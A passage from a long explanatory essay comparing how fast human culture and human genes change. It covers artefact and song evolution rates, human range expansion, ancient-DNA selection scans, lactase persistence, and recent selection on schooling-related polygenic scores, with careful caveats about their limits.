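- 170,577 clinical articles that the *British Medical Journal* published between 1960 and 2008

The researchers tracked dozens of traits over time in each collection. These included loud guitars and smooth harmonies for songs, engine power and the distance between the axles for cars, and topics for novels and articles. The animals were Darwin's finches, a snail and two species of moth. Biologists had followed these populations for decades in the hope of seeing evolution, so the populations evolve quickly for wild animals.

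Leroi's explanation is that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same." When the charts have had little guitar rock for a while, musicians still know how to play it and it sounds fresh again, so someone has a hit with it and others imitate the hit until listeners tire of it. Lambert and colleagues found that many traits kept returning towards a typical value, while for others the typical value itself moved slowly. They think audiences cause both patterns by preferring things that are somewhat new but not too new.

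*Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) found that cultural change is accelerating, and suggested that political opinion might be changing faster too. But charts record which titles are popular, and titles can replace one another faster and faster while musical style changes slowly.

The measured rate of change depends heavily on the material chosen. A collection limited to fossil-fuel cars cannot show a switch to electric ones. The topics of medical articles are also a poor measure of changes in treatment, because a journal may cover the same diseases for 50 years while doctors change almost everything about how they treat them. Leroi told Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the team had no suitable data on computers or mobile phones, and that computers would almost certainly evolve very fast compared with animals.

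Perreault objected in the same article that the animals have generations of around a year. He thinks the relevant question is how fast they would evolve if they lived as long as humans. Leroi accepted that even the slowest cultural objects change faster than human biology, but defended his comparison by arguing that songs also have generations. If a song's offspring are the songs it inspires, a generation takes about a year, because people need time to write, record and release new music.

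Leroi and Perreault are each right about a different question. Leroi measures time in rounds of copying, which makes sense for testing whether culture and genes behave alike per round. A comparison with human genes should use change per calendar year, and both agree that culture is faster by that measure.

The measurements do not conflict much either. Over 50 years, Perreault's trend lines give a typical change of about 11% for artefacts and 3% for animals. That gap is small in data where individual rates differ by factors of thousands, so four unusually fast-changing animals could easily match four kinds of cultural product. Lambert and colleagues' result is most useful as a warning to forecasters that a lot of visible novelty over a few years may leave little net change after 50, at least in things that people's tastes pull back towards the familiar.

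### How quickly humans filled the world's habitats

Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, tried to estimate how culture as a whole, not just parts of it such as arrowheads or songs, affected the spread of humans over the Earth. People now occupy about 51 million square miles (132 million square kilometres) of land. The grey wolf, the next most widespread mammal, occupies about half as much.

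According to ASU News' *How humans took over the planet* (2026), Perreault collected range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then worked out how the area each group covers relates to three signs of how much the group has evolved: its age, its number of species and the variation in its members' body mass. Groups that cover larger areas tend to have evolved more, so the relationship can be used to estimate how old and how varied an ordinary group of mammals would have to be to cover as much area as humans do.

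A group of animals that had spread as widely as humans would be about 88 million years old, dating from well before the end of the dinosaurs, and would include some 2,200 species of very different sizes. Humans spread that widely as one species in about 300,000 years, roughly 300 times faster. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* adds that all living people together are less genetically diverse than single populations of chimpanzees, which also suggests that genetic adaptation played a fairly small part.

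Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of human groups that share a language and close social ties. He concludes that humans are generalists as a species but specialists as groups. Inuit hunters know how to live in Greenland and Kalahari foragers in southern Africa, but neither would do well in the other's environment. New species usually need long geographic isolation to specialise like this. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site's *How humans’ capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread* (2026), Perreault argues that cultural groups can specialise without it, even in densely populated regions.

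The factor of 300 measures how unusual humans are, and culture may not account for all of it. Alex Mesoudi, who thinks culture was probably a key to human success, told Scientific American that social cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some combination of them might be responsible instead. Perreault counts the norms that sustain cooperation as part of culture, so some of this disagreement is about definitions. Intelligence is harder to count as culture. Genetic evolution produced the brains that made complex culture possible, and the estimate cannot separate the effects of those brains from the effects of what people learned from one another.

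The 88 million years are also a rough figure. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* looked at 26,345 lineages and found a modest link between age and range. A lineage one standard deviation older than average had a range only about 0.16 standard deviations larger. That analysis compared species, and the link may be tighter for the larger groups Perreault studied. But if the link is weak, range is a poor guide to age, especially for a range as extreme as the human one. Competitors, mountains and oceans also limit where mammals live, so a small range need not mean slow adaptation.

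The factor also depends on the starting date. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* found that the area of Africa where people could live increased substantially from about 70,000 years ago, as they learned to use more kinds of habitat. Counting from then would make the factor over 1,200 instead of 300. None of these problems comes close to eliminating the gap between cultural and genetic rates, but they are good reasons not to treat 300 as the speed of culture relative to genes in general, and certainly not to apply it to the next century.

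### Canoes, roofs and households

Some parts of a culture change much faster than others, even within a single object. Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich showed this in 2008 with Polynesian canoes. Functional features, such as the construction of the hull or the presence of an outrigger, changed more slowly than decorative ones, such as geometric carvings and feathers, according to the summary in Currie and Mace's *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* (2014). The likely reason is that a badly designed hull can drown the crew, so people abandon bad designs quickly and keep good ones, whereas a new carving puts nobody at risk.

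Currie and Mace looked for the same pattern in 28 customs and institutions that anthropologists had recorded in 100 Austronesian-speaking societies of Southeast Asia and the Pacific and 112 Bantu-speaking societies of sub-Saharan Africa. They used family trees of the languages to infer which societies were closely related, then calculated the smallest number of changes that could have produced the recorded customs. If two sister societies both have thatched roofs, for example, their common ancestor probably did too, so no change is needed to explain the roofs.

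Customs that dealt directly with the environment changed less than social ones in both regions. Roofing materials changed about 5 times among the Bantu speakers and 2 times among the Austronesian speakers, while domestic organisation (who lives together) changed about 39 and 49 times. Customs that changed often in one region also tended to change often in the other, with a correlation of 0.65 after allowing for differences in the data, although the regions' histories had little in common. Floor level was one exception, changing only twice in the Bantu speakers' houses but about 24 times in the Austronesian speakers'.

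Currie and Mace suggest that people can easily tell whether a roof or a crop works, while the effects of an inheritance rule are indirect and differ between members of society. Perreault's 2012 figures cover artefacts such as stone points and cooking pots, which are mostly functional, so his typical rates may be too low for decoration and some social customs.

Technology is not always the slow part of culture. Practical tests slow change when people already have a good design and conditions stay the same, as with a canoe hull that generations of sailors have refined. The same tests should make people switch quickly when a much better design is within reach, as is the case for computers but mostly wasn't for Polynesian hulls.

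### Artefacts are not institutions, and animals are not people

None of this evidence includes a rate for human genes. Perreault's 2012 study and that of Lambert and colleagues both compare human artefacts with the bodies of other species. The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of what the human rate might be. If selection shifted a trait such as height by 0.02 SD per generation for 1,000 years, the average would change by about 3%, compared with 6% for the typical animal and 42% for the typical artefact. But the 0.02 is an assumption, and only DNA from dated skeletons can show what selection actually did.

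Darwins also leave out most of what makes a cultural change important, because they measure only changes in size. Slavery, monotheism and the right to vote have no length or width, so darwins cannot measure a change such as the abolition of slavery. Perreault says it is unclear how far his results extend to norms, institutions and political structures.

Even when something can be measured, its size may have little to do with its effects. The slowest rate in Perreault's collection, 7 darwins, is for the height of the type blocks that printers used in Annapolis, Maryland. At that rate, their height would change by less than a tenth of a percent in a century, regardless of what the printers printed with them.

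## Ancient DNA: genetic change since the start of farming

Until about ten years ago, researchers who wanted to measure genetic change in humans had large samples of DNA only from living people.

### The claim that human evolution sped up

In *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007) concluded from living people's DNA that natural selection in humans had accelerated greatly during the last 40,000 years. They analysed 3.9 million positions at which people's DNA differs, in groups of European, African and East Asian ancestry.

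Their method relies on the DNA around a variant. A new mutation arises on one chromosome, so the first people to inherit it also inherit the DNA around it. But chromosomes exchange pieces when eggs and sperm form, which gradually breaks up the original stretch. In a stretch of a million DNA letters, an exchange happens about once in 100 generations. After 200 generations, about 13% of the copies would still have the whole stretch, and after 2,000 generations practically none would. A variant that is common but still sits in a long unbroken stretch must have spread quickly, which rarely happens through drift. The length of the stretch also gives the variant's rough age.

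The team found hundreds of such variants. That alone doesn't show an acceleration, because older cases are harder to detect with this method, so the team also used genetic diversity as evidence. When a variant spreads to everybody, the DNA next to it spreads too, which removes the differences between people in that part of the genome. If selection had always been as frequent as the recent cases implied, human DNA would have at most a tenth of the diversity it has.

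In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks gives two reasons for the acceleration. New climates, and later farming, exposed people to new foods and diseases. The population also grew more than a hundredfold, which gave useful mutations proportionally more chances to occur.

In a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release at the time, he said that people today differ more from people of 5,000 years ago than those people did from Neanderthals. That can't be true of the genome as a whole, because the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated more than 500,000 years ago. At most, it might be true of the variants that selection spread.

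Hawks now acknowledges several weaknesses in the early work. The method could detect only new, strongly advantageous mutations and missed selection on older variants. Many of the statistical models also assumed that populations stayed put, whereas prehistoric groups grew, mixed and disappeared. DNA from dated skeletons avoids much of this guesswork, because researchers can see how common a variant was at different times.

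### How to find selection in old skeletons

Comparing a variant's frequency in old and recent skeletons can't by itself show natural selection, because migration also changes frequencies. Farmers from southwest Asia spread across Europe, and herders from the steppe followed in the Bronze Age. A variant that was common among the newcomers would have become more common in Europe even if it didn't help its carriers survive or reproduce.

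Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, designed a test that allows for this. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the neighbouring Near East over the past 18,000 years, including 10,016 with new data, and from 6,438 people living today.

They began by calculating how similar each person's DNA is to everyone else's. People from related populations come out as similar, so these figures capture the effects of migration and drift without anyone having to reconstruct the migrations. Then, for each of 9.7 million variants, they fitted this equation:

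ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + s × t + g

Here p is the variant's frequency in the population a person belonged to, and t is when that person lived. The constant α sets the variant's overall level. The term g is the part of the frequency that genetically similar people share, regardless of when they lived. Steady selection makes the logarithm of the odds rise in a straight line over time, and s is the slope of that line. The test is whether a model with this steady trend fits much better than one with g alone.

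Akbari and colleagues then had to decide how strong a signal must be to count as evidence of selection. The standard threshold would have let through far too many variants. They looked for independent evidence in the UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 British volunteers with data on their DNA and health. Variants that affect the body should be more common among those that selection favoured. The share of variants with a known link to some trait rose with the strength of the signal, up to about five times the share among random variants, and then levelled off. This suggests that nearly all variants beyond that point were under selection, so they set the threshold there. In simulated populations without directional selection, the share never rose.

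They found 479 places in the genome, or loci, where the probability of directional selection is above 99%. Of these, 69 are in HLA, a region packed with immune genes. Comparable scans had found 12 loci in 2015 and 21 in 2024. A looser threshold, at which about half the results should be false, gives 7,689 loci outside HLA, so the true number is probably above 3,800. Of 38 loci outside HLA that five earlier scans had reported, only 18 passed the new test. Most of the others seem to have been effects of population mixture.

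In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (2026), Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson used a different method and found far fewer signals: 24 in Europe, four in East Asia and three in the Americas. They had data from only 7,244 ancient and modern people, and their simulations suggest that even in Europe they would miss about half of variants with a 2% advantage. Their ranking of European variants resembles that of other scans, and they attribute most of the difference in the number of signals to the threshold each study uses. They think it is still unclear how accurately anyone can identify the weaker cases.

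### How strong selection was, and how much it changed

Akbari and colleagues report that, outside HLA, the median strength of selection at the loci that passed is 0.86% per generation, with a range from 0.43% to 4.3%. Their scale differs slightly from the one in the formula for a favoured variant, because they count time in steps of two generations. The log-odds therefore rise by only s/2 in each 29-year generation, and s is roughly the advantage of people with two copies over people with none. At the median strength, a variant that starts at 10% reaches about 33% after 10,000 years, and one that starts at 50% reaches 50.4% after a century.

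The known cases are those where selection was strong enough to detect, so the typical selected variant has probably changed more slowly. One of the fastest, a variant in HLA, rose from about 0% to about 20% in the last 4,000 years, or half a percentage point per century on average. People with two copies are 19 times as likely to have coeliac disease or gluten sensitivity. The variant presumably spread because it protected carriers against an infection.

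Selection can also reverse. A variant of the gene TYK2 rose from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. More than 80% of people with two copies develop serious tuberculosis, so the variant may have become harmful once the disease was widespread in Europe. How it helped people before then is unknown.

Variants that influence blood, immunity and inflammation are heavily over-represented among the loci that passed the test for selection, and selection on them intensified in the Bronze Age. Larger populations, new diets and living close to animals are the likely reasons. Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* that selection made the immune system more active overall.

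Yet directional selection accounts for only about 2% of all the change in variant frequencies. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen variants, Akbari and colleagues calculated

share due to directional selection = s² × var(t) / (s² × var(t) + σ²)

where var(t) is the spread of the dates and σ² is the size of the changes that the steady trend leaves unexplained. The average was 2.16%. Migration, drift and selection without a constant direction make up the rest. This does not contradict the finding of thousands of selected loci, because frequencies changed so much for other reasons that even 2% of the total leaves room for them.

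The people who carried new ancestry into Europe were farmers and then herders, whose ways of life could feed more people on the same land. So a good part of Europe's genetic change probably had a cultural cause and didn't require any variant to be useful in itself. Hawks adds that selection and population history are hard to separate. If people with useful variants had more surviving children and spread into new areas, a test that excludes changes due to migration will miss some of selection's effect.

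Hawks thinks the new results confirm the acceleration. In 2007 his team guessed that selection had affected about one gene in seven, and he notes that 3,800 loci would correspond to about one in six. The match may be partly luck, because the 2007 figure covered new mutations over 40,000 years, while the new one covers old and new variants over 10,000 years in one part of the world.

Akbari and colleagues are more cautious. If selection had been this widespread for tens of thousands of years, and always in the same direction, many variants should by now be universal in one population and absent from another, but only a handful are. One explanation is that selection accelerated, and the stronger selection on immune genes in the Bronze Age supports this. The explanation they call simplest is that selection on any given variant keeps changing, so few variants ever become universal. About a third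 of the favoured variants are ten times older than they would be if selection had always favoured them as it did recently. Changing selection would explain the shortage of universal variants even if selection had not accelerated.

### Polygenic scores over 10,000 years

For traits that depend on many variants, such as body fat, Akbari and colleagues calculated polygenic scores for the ancient people, using 563 sets of association results from people of European ancestry today. They tested whether the average score changed with date by more than relatedness could explain. A second test ignored the sizes of the variants' effects and used only their direction, and a third compared each variant's effect with its selection coefficient. Only 44 of the 563 sets passed all three, including those in this table:

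| Polygenic score for | Change over 10,000 years | Average per century |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 SD | +0.018 SD |
| Household income | +1.12 SD | +0.011 SD |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 SD | +0.007 SD |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 SD | +0.006 SD |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 SD | −0.007 SD |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 SD | −0.010 SD |

The unit is the SD of the score among living people, and the standard errors are between 0.10 and 0.13 SD.

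These rates are very low. There are about 345 generations in 10,000 years, so the score for intelligence tests rose by about 0.002 SD per generation, a tenth of the 0.02 SD in the earlier example of selection on height. Even the skin-colour score, which changed the most of any in the table, moved by only 0.005 SD per generation. South Korean women's height gain of 20 cm in a century was about 3.7 SD, or 500 times the average change per century in the intelligence score. This ratio is only a rough guide because it compares a measured trait with a genetic score, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

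Most of the rise in the three behavioural scores (intelligence tests, schooling and income) happened more than 2,000 years ago. Since then the trend has been close to zero, and in Iceland the schooling score fell during the last century. Projecting the 10,000-year average into the future would therefore be misleading.

### What selection may have acted on

Nobody in the Bronze Age had years of schooling in the modern sense, and household income would have been impossible to measure for nearly all of the period. Smoking is an even clearer case, because its score fell by 0.68 SD over 10,000 years although tobacco reached Europe only in the 16th century. Selection must have acted on other effects of these variants.

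Selection on metabolism is one possible explanation for the rise in the schooling score. In living people, the genetic variants associated with less body fat and less type 2 diabetes overlap strongly with those associated with higher test results, more schooling and higher income. Selection against storing fat could therefore have raised the schooling score as a by-product, or selection on traits linked to schooling could have reduced the genetic tendency to store fat. Akbari and colleagues split the schooling score into cognitive and non-cognitive parts to try to narrow this down. Both parts rose, and the difference was too small to interpret. The score for brain volume showed no trend.

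Hawks suggests a more social explanation, arguing that the people with the most descendants today were those who managed to live in large groups, put up with poor new foods and look after animals. Any genetic variants that made these choices slightly more likely would therefore have spread. This explanation fits the results, but many others would too.

It also seems odd that behavioural and psychiatric variants are not over-represented among the 479 loci. Akbari and colleagues explain that such traits depend on so many variants that selection on each one is too weak to detect. They had to remove between 449 and 1,056 loci before the three behavioural trends stopped being significant. The explanation is reasonable, but trends that depend entirely on adding up tiny effects could be distorted by small systematic errors.

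### Could the trends be errors?

A score may work badly in ancient people. Many of the variants in it have no effect of their own but usually occur next to one that does. Populations, including past ones, differ in which variants occur together, so a variant that is a good marker today may have been useless 8,000 years ago. Hawks points out that calculating a score from an ancient genome is trivial, but that the result may be a poor guide to how populations differed. Bad markers would usually obscure a real trend rather than create a false one, but they make estimates of its size unreliable.

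Population structure is more worrying, because it can create a false trend. Suppose that British people with more ancestry from one ancient group happen to live in richer regions. In a genetic study of income, variants common in that group will then appear to raise income even though they don't. When the group's ancestry became more common in the past, the genetic score for income would have risen too, and the rise would look like selection.

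Failing to correct for relatedness can greatly exaggerate a trend, as height shows. Akbari and colleagues found a trend in the height score that chance would produce with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵⁸, but it disappeared when they corrected for relatedness. Irving-Pease, Refoyo-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, had already traced the height difference between northern and southern Europe to different amounts of steppe ancestry rather than to selection. Mikhailova (2023), in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, describes an earlier study of 827 ancient Europeans that reported rising scores for both height and intelligence. Because migration can produce a rising height score, a rising intelligence score is not enough evidence of selection on its own.

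Akbari and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with data from East Asia. Ancestry differences within East Asia are unrelated to those within Europe, so a score from East Asian data can't contain the European bias. The schooling score calculated from these data still rose in ancient West Eurasians. Schooling was the only one of 31 traits to pass a strict threshold in all three tests.

They also used studies of families. A child receives a random half of each parent's variants, so comparing the variants that parents passed on with those they did not separates a variant's effect in the child from the effects of ancestry and the home. The schooling trend appeared here too, but weakly. In the three tests, the probability of it arising by chance was between 1.5% and 2.9%, which would not pass a threshold that allows for the 34 traits they tried. The family samples are small, with a median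 of about 13,000 people, so a weak result is to be expected even if the trend is real.

Together, these checks make it hard to dismiss the schooling trend as an effect of migration. They are weaker evidence of how large the trend was, and they cannot show what selection favoured.

Other trends are less certain. Akbari and colleagues found that the score for waist-to-hip ratio fell by 0.76 SD. Colbran and colleagues found that the variants for women's waist-to-hip ratio stayed closer to their expected frequencies than they would by chance, both in Europe and elsewhere, which suggests that selection kept the ratio stable. Colbran's team counted only variants with very strong evidence and ignored the sizes of their effects, so the two teams may have examined largely different variants. Colbran's team also found a shift in one direction for body mass index in Europe, but could not rule out that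 population structure caused it. They did not test schooling, income or intelligence.

None of these results measure the abilities of ancient people. The scores come from associations in modern industrial societies, and what a Bronze Age farmer could do depended on health, upbringing and learning, which can't be read from DNA. The results don't justify comparisons between living populations either. The test is designed to detect change over time within West Eurasia and to set aside differences between groups. Polygenic scores are also less accurate outside the population whose data researchers used to build them, and a difference in scores still wouldn't account for the effects of environment.

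### Similar selection in East Asia

Barton, Rohland and colleagues, in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia. They found 40 clear signals of selection, fewer than in the west mostly because the sample was smaller. As in the west, selection particularly affected traits related to immunity, metabolism and the heart.

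Signals of selection in West Eurasia and East Asia are highly correlated, both for single variants and for polygenic scores. People in the two regions took up farming separately, so the most likely common cause is the new way of life. Skin colour is an exception, because West Eurasians became lighter during the last 10,000 years, while most of the lightening in East Asia happened earlier.

Colbran and colleagues also found signals of selection shared by Europe and East Asia. A set of variants at the gene FADS1, which helps the body make certain fatty acids, spread in both regions, probably as an adaptation to a diet of mostly plants. The variants' selective advantage stayed at around 1% in Europe but grew in East Asia over the last 100 generations.

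The evidence from other regions is thin. Colbran and colleagues found no significant signals of selection in Africa or South Asia, but their test had little statistical power there. DNA survives poorly in hot climates, so Africa may remain hard to study. Hawks's earlier work on living people suggested that strong selection began somewhat sooner in Africa than elsewhere, which he attributed to earlier population growth.

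### Milk: culture moved first

Dairying is the best-documented case of culture changing human genes. Babies digest milk sugar, or lactose, with the enzyme lactase. Most people stop making much of it after childhood, and undigested lactose then reaches the large intestine, where bacteria ferment it. According to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*, this often causes pain, bloating and diarrhoea. In Europe, a change of one DNA letter near the lactase gene lets people keep making the enzyme for life. One copy of the change is enough to produce this trait, which is called lactase persistence.

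Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, compared the history of milk use with that of the genetic variant for lactase persistence. Fat soaks into pottery and can last for thousands of years, and its carbon isotopes distinguish milk fat from the body fat of cattle, sheep and goats. The team collected 6,899 animal-fat residues from 554 sites. The earliest milk residues come from northwest Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC, although the ages at which herders slaughtered sheep and goats suggest that dairying began in southwest Asia two thousand years earlier. The first farmers brought dairying to most of Europe.

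*The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) notes that the lactase persistence variant was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe. The oldest known carrier lived around 4700 to 4600 BC, and the variant did not become reasonably common until about 2000 BC. People had therefore been using milk for at least 4,000 years, and possibly 6,000 or more, before many of them could digest it fully as adults.

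The variant's small advantage explains part of this delay. Evershed and colleagues estimate that the advantage averaged 1.1% to 1.7% per generation. If the variant's odds grew by 1.4% per generation, it would need about 300 generations, or 8,400 years, to rise from a frequency of 1% to 40%.

The reason the variant helped is less clear. Evershed and colleagues tested the usual explanation, that milk was valuable food for those who could digest it. If so, selection should have been strongest where people used the most milk. But a model that set the strength of selection by the share of pots with milk fat explained the variant's rise no better than one in which selection was the same everywhere and at all times.

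Data from living people don't give the usual explanation much support either. Among about 337,000 British volunteers in the UK Biobank, 92% of those without the lactase persistence variant mainly used fresh cow's milk. The variant had almost no effect on death rates, number of children, vitamin D or bone density.

Evershed and colleagues think that lacking the variant was harmless except in hard times, when it could be fatal. During a famine, people might finish their other food and drink fresh milk, which contains more lactose than fermented products such as yoghurt. The resulting diarrhoea is unpleasant for a healthy person, but it can kill someone who is severely malnourished. Infections could have had a similar effect, since diarrhoea is also more dangerous for a person who is already losing fluid. The University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance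 in Europe* says that people without the variant were more likely to die "before or during their reproductive years".

To test these ideas, the team estimated past population sizes and settlement densities from more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates. They treated population swings as a sign of famine and dense settlement as a sign of infection. The data on the variant were 689 times as probable if selection followed population swings as under constant selection, and 284 times as probable if it followed settlement density.

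These ratios are impressive, but they don't establish the cause. Both measures are indirect, and crop failures, epidemics and migrations often came together. A model based on sunlight also did better than the one based on milk use. That would fit the older theory that milk helped northern Europeans who lacked vitamin D, although the British data count against it. Healthy modern volunteers are a poor guide to how milk affected starving Neolithic farmers. Irving-Pease and colleagues also found that selection in the region around the lactase gene began thousands of years before the persistence variant appeared, so selection must first have favoured some other variant nearby.

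The order of events is much more certain than the cause. Thousands of years before the variant was common, dairying created the conditions in which it was useful. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, describe strong selection for lactase persistence in several populations of Eurasia and Africa, so such selection happened more than once.

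This variant seems to have little influence on culture, although gene–culture coevolution is supposed to work in both directions. If 92% of British people who lack it use milk, it can't have much effect on who keeps cows today. Dairying doesn't always lead to the genetic change, either. *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease* (Callaway, 2022) reports that dairying is widespread on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common.

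Colbran and colleagues infer that selection for the lactase persistence variant was strong in Europe until about 100 generations ago, then declined to little or nothing. Milk drinking has kept spreading even where lactase persistence is very rare. In China, for example, milk consumption has increased more than 25-fold in five decades, which is less than two generations.

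## Living populations: genetic and social change since 1900

Ancient DNA is too coarse to show what selection has done in the last few generations. Researchers can measure selection more directly in living people by checking whether those with certain gene variants have more children.

### Selection measured by counting children

Researchers first wait until people are old enough to have finished having children. They divide each person's number of children by the average for everyone born in the same year, so that a baby boom does not look like selection. Then they fit a line to the result:

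relative number of children = α + β × polygenic score + error

If the score has an SD of 1, β is the expected change in the average score from this generation to the next. For example, if people whose score is one SD above average have 3% fewer children than average, β is −0.03, and the next generation's average score should be 0.03 SD lower. This is the breeder's equation with a heritability of 1, because children inherit the variants themselves and on average get half of each parent's score.

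The method doesn't show why people with a high score have fewer children, but variants become rarer if their carriers have fewer children for any reason, even one unrelated to what the variants do.

### Iceland: a slow fall in the schooling score

Iceland is unusually well suited to studying how genetic variants linked to schooling relate to family size, because a genealogical database covers nearly everyone born there after 1910. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated genetic scores for schooling for over 150,000 Icelanders, using associations between variants and schooling in 278,948 people in other countries. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, women with a score one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer.

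Nearly all of this difference comes from early births. Women with higher scores had fewer children before age 30 and more after it. The later births made up for the earlier shortfall, except for the gap in births at age 21 or younger. Without those births, which were 18% of the total, the score had no relationship with family size. The pattern for men was similar, but a year or two later in life.

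Long education doesn't explain all of it either. Among women who had only the compulsory ten years of schooling, those with a score one SD higher still had 0.079 fewer children. Men with more education had slightly more children, while men with higher scores had fewer, so judging by men's schooling and family size alone would give the wrong direction of genetic change. Kong and colleagues suspect that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards.

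The resulting decline in the average score was 0.018 SD per decade of birth among the 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990 whose DNA the team had. This figure is too high because people with higher scores live longer and the team collected its samples from 1998 onwards, so the oldest people sampled had a higher average score than their generation as a whole. Among people born from 1940 onwards, for whom this matters much less, the average score fell by 0.012 SD per decade.

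Kong and colleagues also calculated the expected decline from the numbers of children:

change per year = b/(ac) − d × ln(a/2)/c²

Here a is the average number of children, b is the difference in that number per SD of the score, c is the average age at which people have their children, and d is the difference in that age per SD. The first term is the effect of having fewer children, and the second is the effect of having them later, which in a growing population also reduces a person's share of future generations. For women, a = 2.84, b = −0.084, c = 27.5 and d = 0.46, which gives −0.00129 SD per year. The figure for men is −0.00079. Children get half their DNA from each parent, so the overall change is the average of the two, or about −0.010 SD per decade. The team used this estimate for the whole period.

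The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling. It explains 3.74% of the differences in education between Icelanders, while Kong and colleagues assume that all variants together would explain 30%. If the missing variants affect family size in the same way, the rate of decline should grow with the square root of the share explained. The full genetic component would then be falling by

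0.010 × √(30/3.74) ≈ 0.028 SD per decade

The square-root rule held almost exactly when tested with a weaker score that explained 2.52% of the differences. That is reassuring, but extrapolating from 3.74% to 30% is a much bigger step than from 2.52% to 3.74%.

### Britain: whom selection affects, and a possible reason

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, compared 33 polygenic scores with number of children among 409,629 British people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank. Scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health generally went with fewer children, and 23 of the 33 relationships were statistically significant. Biobank volunteers are healthier and better educated than the average Briton. When the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population, the effects grew by 48% on average, so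 unweighted studies probably underestimate selection.

In a blog post, *Natural selection what's the effect*, Hugh-Jones puts the fall in the British schooling score at 0.03 SD per generation, after correcting an error that had made the fall look larger. At 28 years per generation, that is about 0.011 SD per decade, close to Iceland's rate. PsyPost's *Human evolution in the USA* reports a faster fall in an American study, about 0.055 SD per generation, but for a different score, which predicts results on cognitive tests.

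In Britain, selection was several times stronger among people with low incomes than among people with high incomes, and also stronger among less educated people and those living without a partner. Among women who had their first child at 22 or later, selection was mostly in the opposite direction. This fits the Icelandic finding that early births account for the decline.

Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the pattern with an economic theory of family size. A higher wage makes children easier to afford (the income effect), but it also means that a parent gives up more money for every hour spent on childcare (the substitution effect). In their simplest model, a person with wage W has N children, each of whom takes up a share b of the parent's time, which leaves an income of Y = (1 − bN)W. The person's wellbeing is u(Y) + aN, where a is how much they value each child. A rise in the wage then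 changes the value of one more child by

−b u′(Y) − bY u″(Y)

The first term is the substitution effect and is negative. The second is the income effect, which is positive because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. With the form of u in the researchers' fuller model, the sum equals −b(1 − σ)/Y^σ, where σ measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If σ is a little below 1, a higher wage discourages people from having children, but much less so when income is already high. Gene variants that help people earn more will then become rarer, mainly because higher wages discourage people with low incomes from having children. This effect is also larger when b is large, as it is for single parents.

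The theory fits the differences between groups well, but the researchers chose the model with those differences in view, so two other checks are more informative. Selection worked most strongly against the scores most closely linked to earnings and education, and differences in education accounted for about a quarter of the typical effect. The researchers also considered whether people with certain scores simply take more risks, but adjusting for attitudes to risk barely changed the results.

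Common and rare variants seem to be moving in opposite directions. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* that British people with rare, damaging variants that substantially lower intelligence tend to have fewer children, especially the men. The polygenic scores leave out these variants, so a falling schooling score reflects only part of the genetic trend.

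### Estonia: behaviour moving against selection

A trait does not always change in the direction that selection favours. In *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, Meitern and Hõrak (2025) used Estonia's population register to study people born between 1925 and 1977. Among mothers, those who started earlier had more children, at every level of education. Women's average age at first birth fell until the generation born in 1965, then rose even though selection still favoured starting early. Among women with higher education, it rose from 24.4 years for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977.

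Selection for earlier first births was weak by comparison. Among women with higher education, the selection differential for age at first birth was about −0.14 SD. Assuming a heritability of 0.3 and an SD of five years, the breeder's equation predicts that selection would lower the average age by about two and a half months per generation. The actual average rose by three years over 11 years of births.

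Meitern and Hõrak connect the change to the end of the Soviet system. Under that system, young couples were more likely to get a state-owned flat if they had a child, and education hardly affected pay. In 1989, university graduates earned 8% more than the average wage. After the market economy arrived, the reasons for having children early disappeared and education became far more valuable.

Education also became more valuable to men looking for a partner, which may be why selection on schooling now differs between the sexes. Over the whole period, women with only primary education had 2.14 children on average, compared with 1.74 for women with higher education. Men with only primary education had 1.64, compared with 1.98 for men with higher education, and most of that gap opened up among those born since 1950. The register misses some fathers, who are probably less educated than average,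 so the true gap for men may be smaller. Because the study has no DNA data, it shows which behaviours went with large families but not whether any gene variant became more or less common.

Selection on the timing of births can have a visible effect where conditions are stable. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a historical Canadian population with large families and little social change, in which the age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years, apparently in response to selection. Among highly educated Estonian women, the age at first birth rose about 13 times as fast. But stable conditions may not be enough. Meitern and Hõrak cite a study of pre-industrial Finns in which the age at first birth stayed fairly high for 350 years despite strong selection for starting earlier.

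### Schooling and test scores rose

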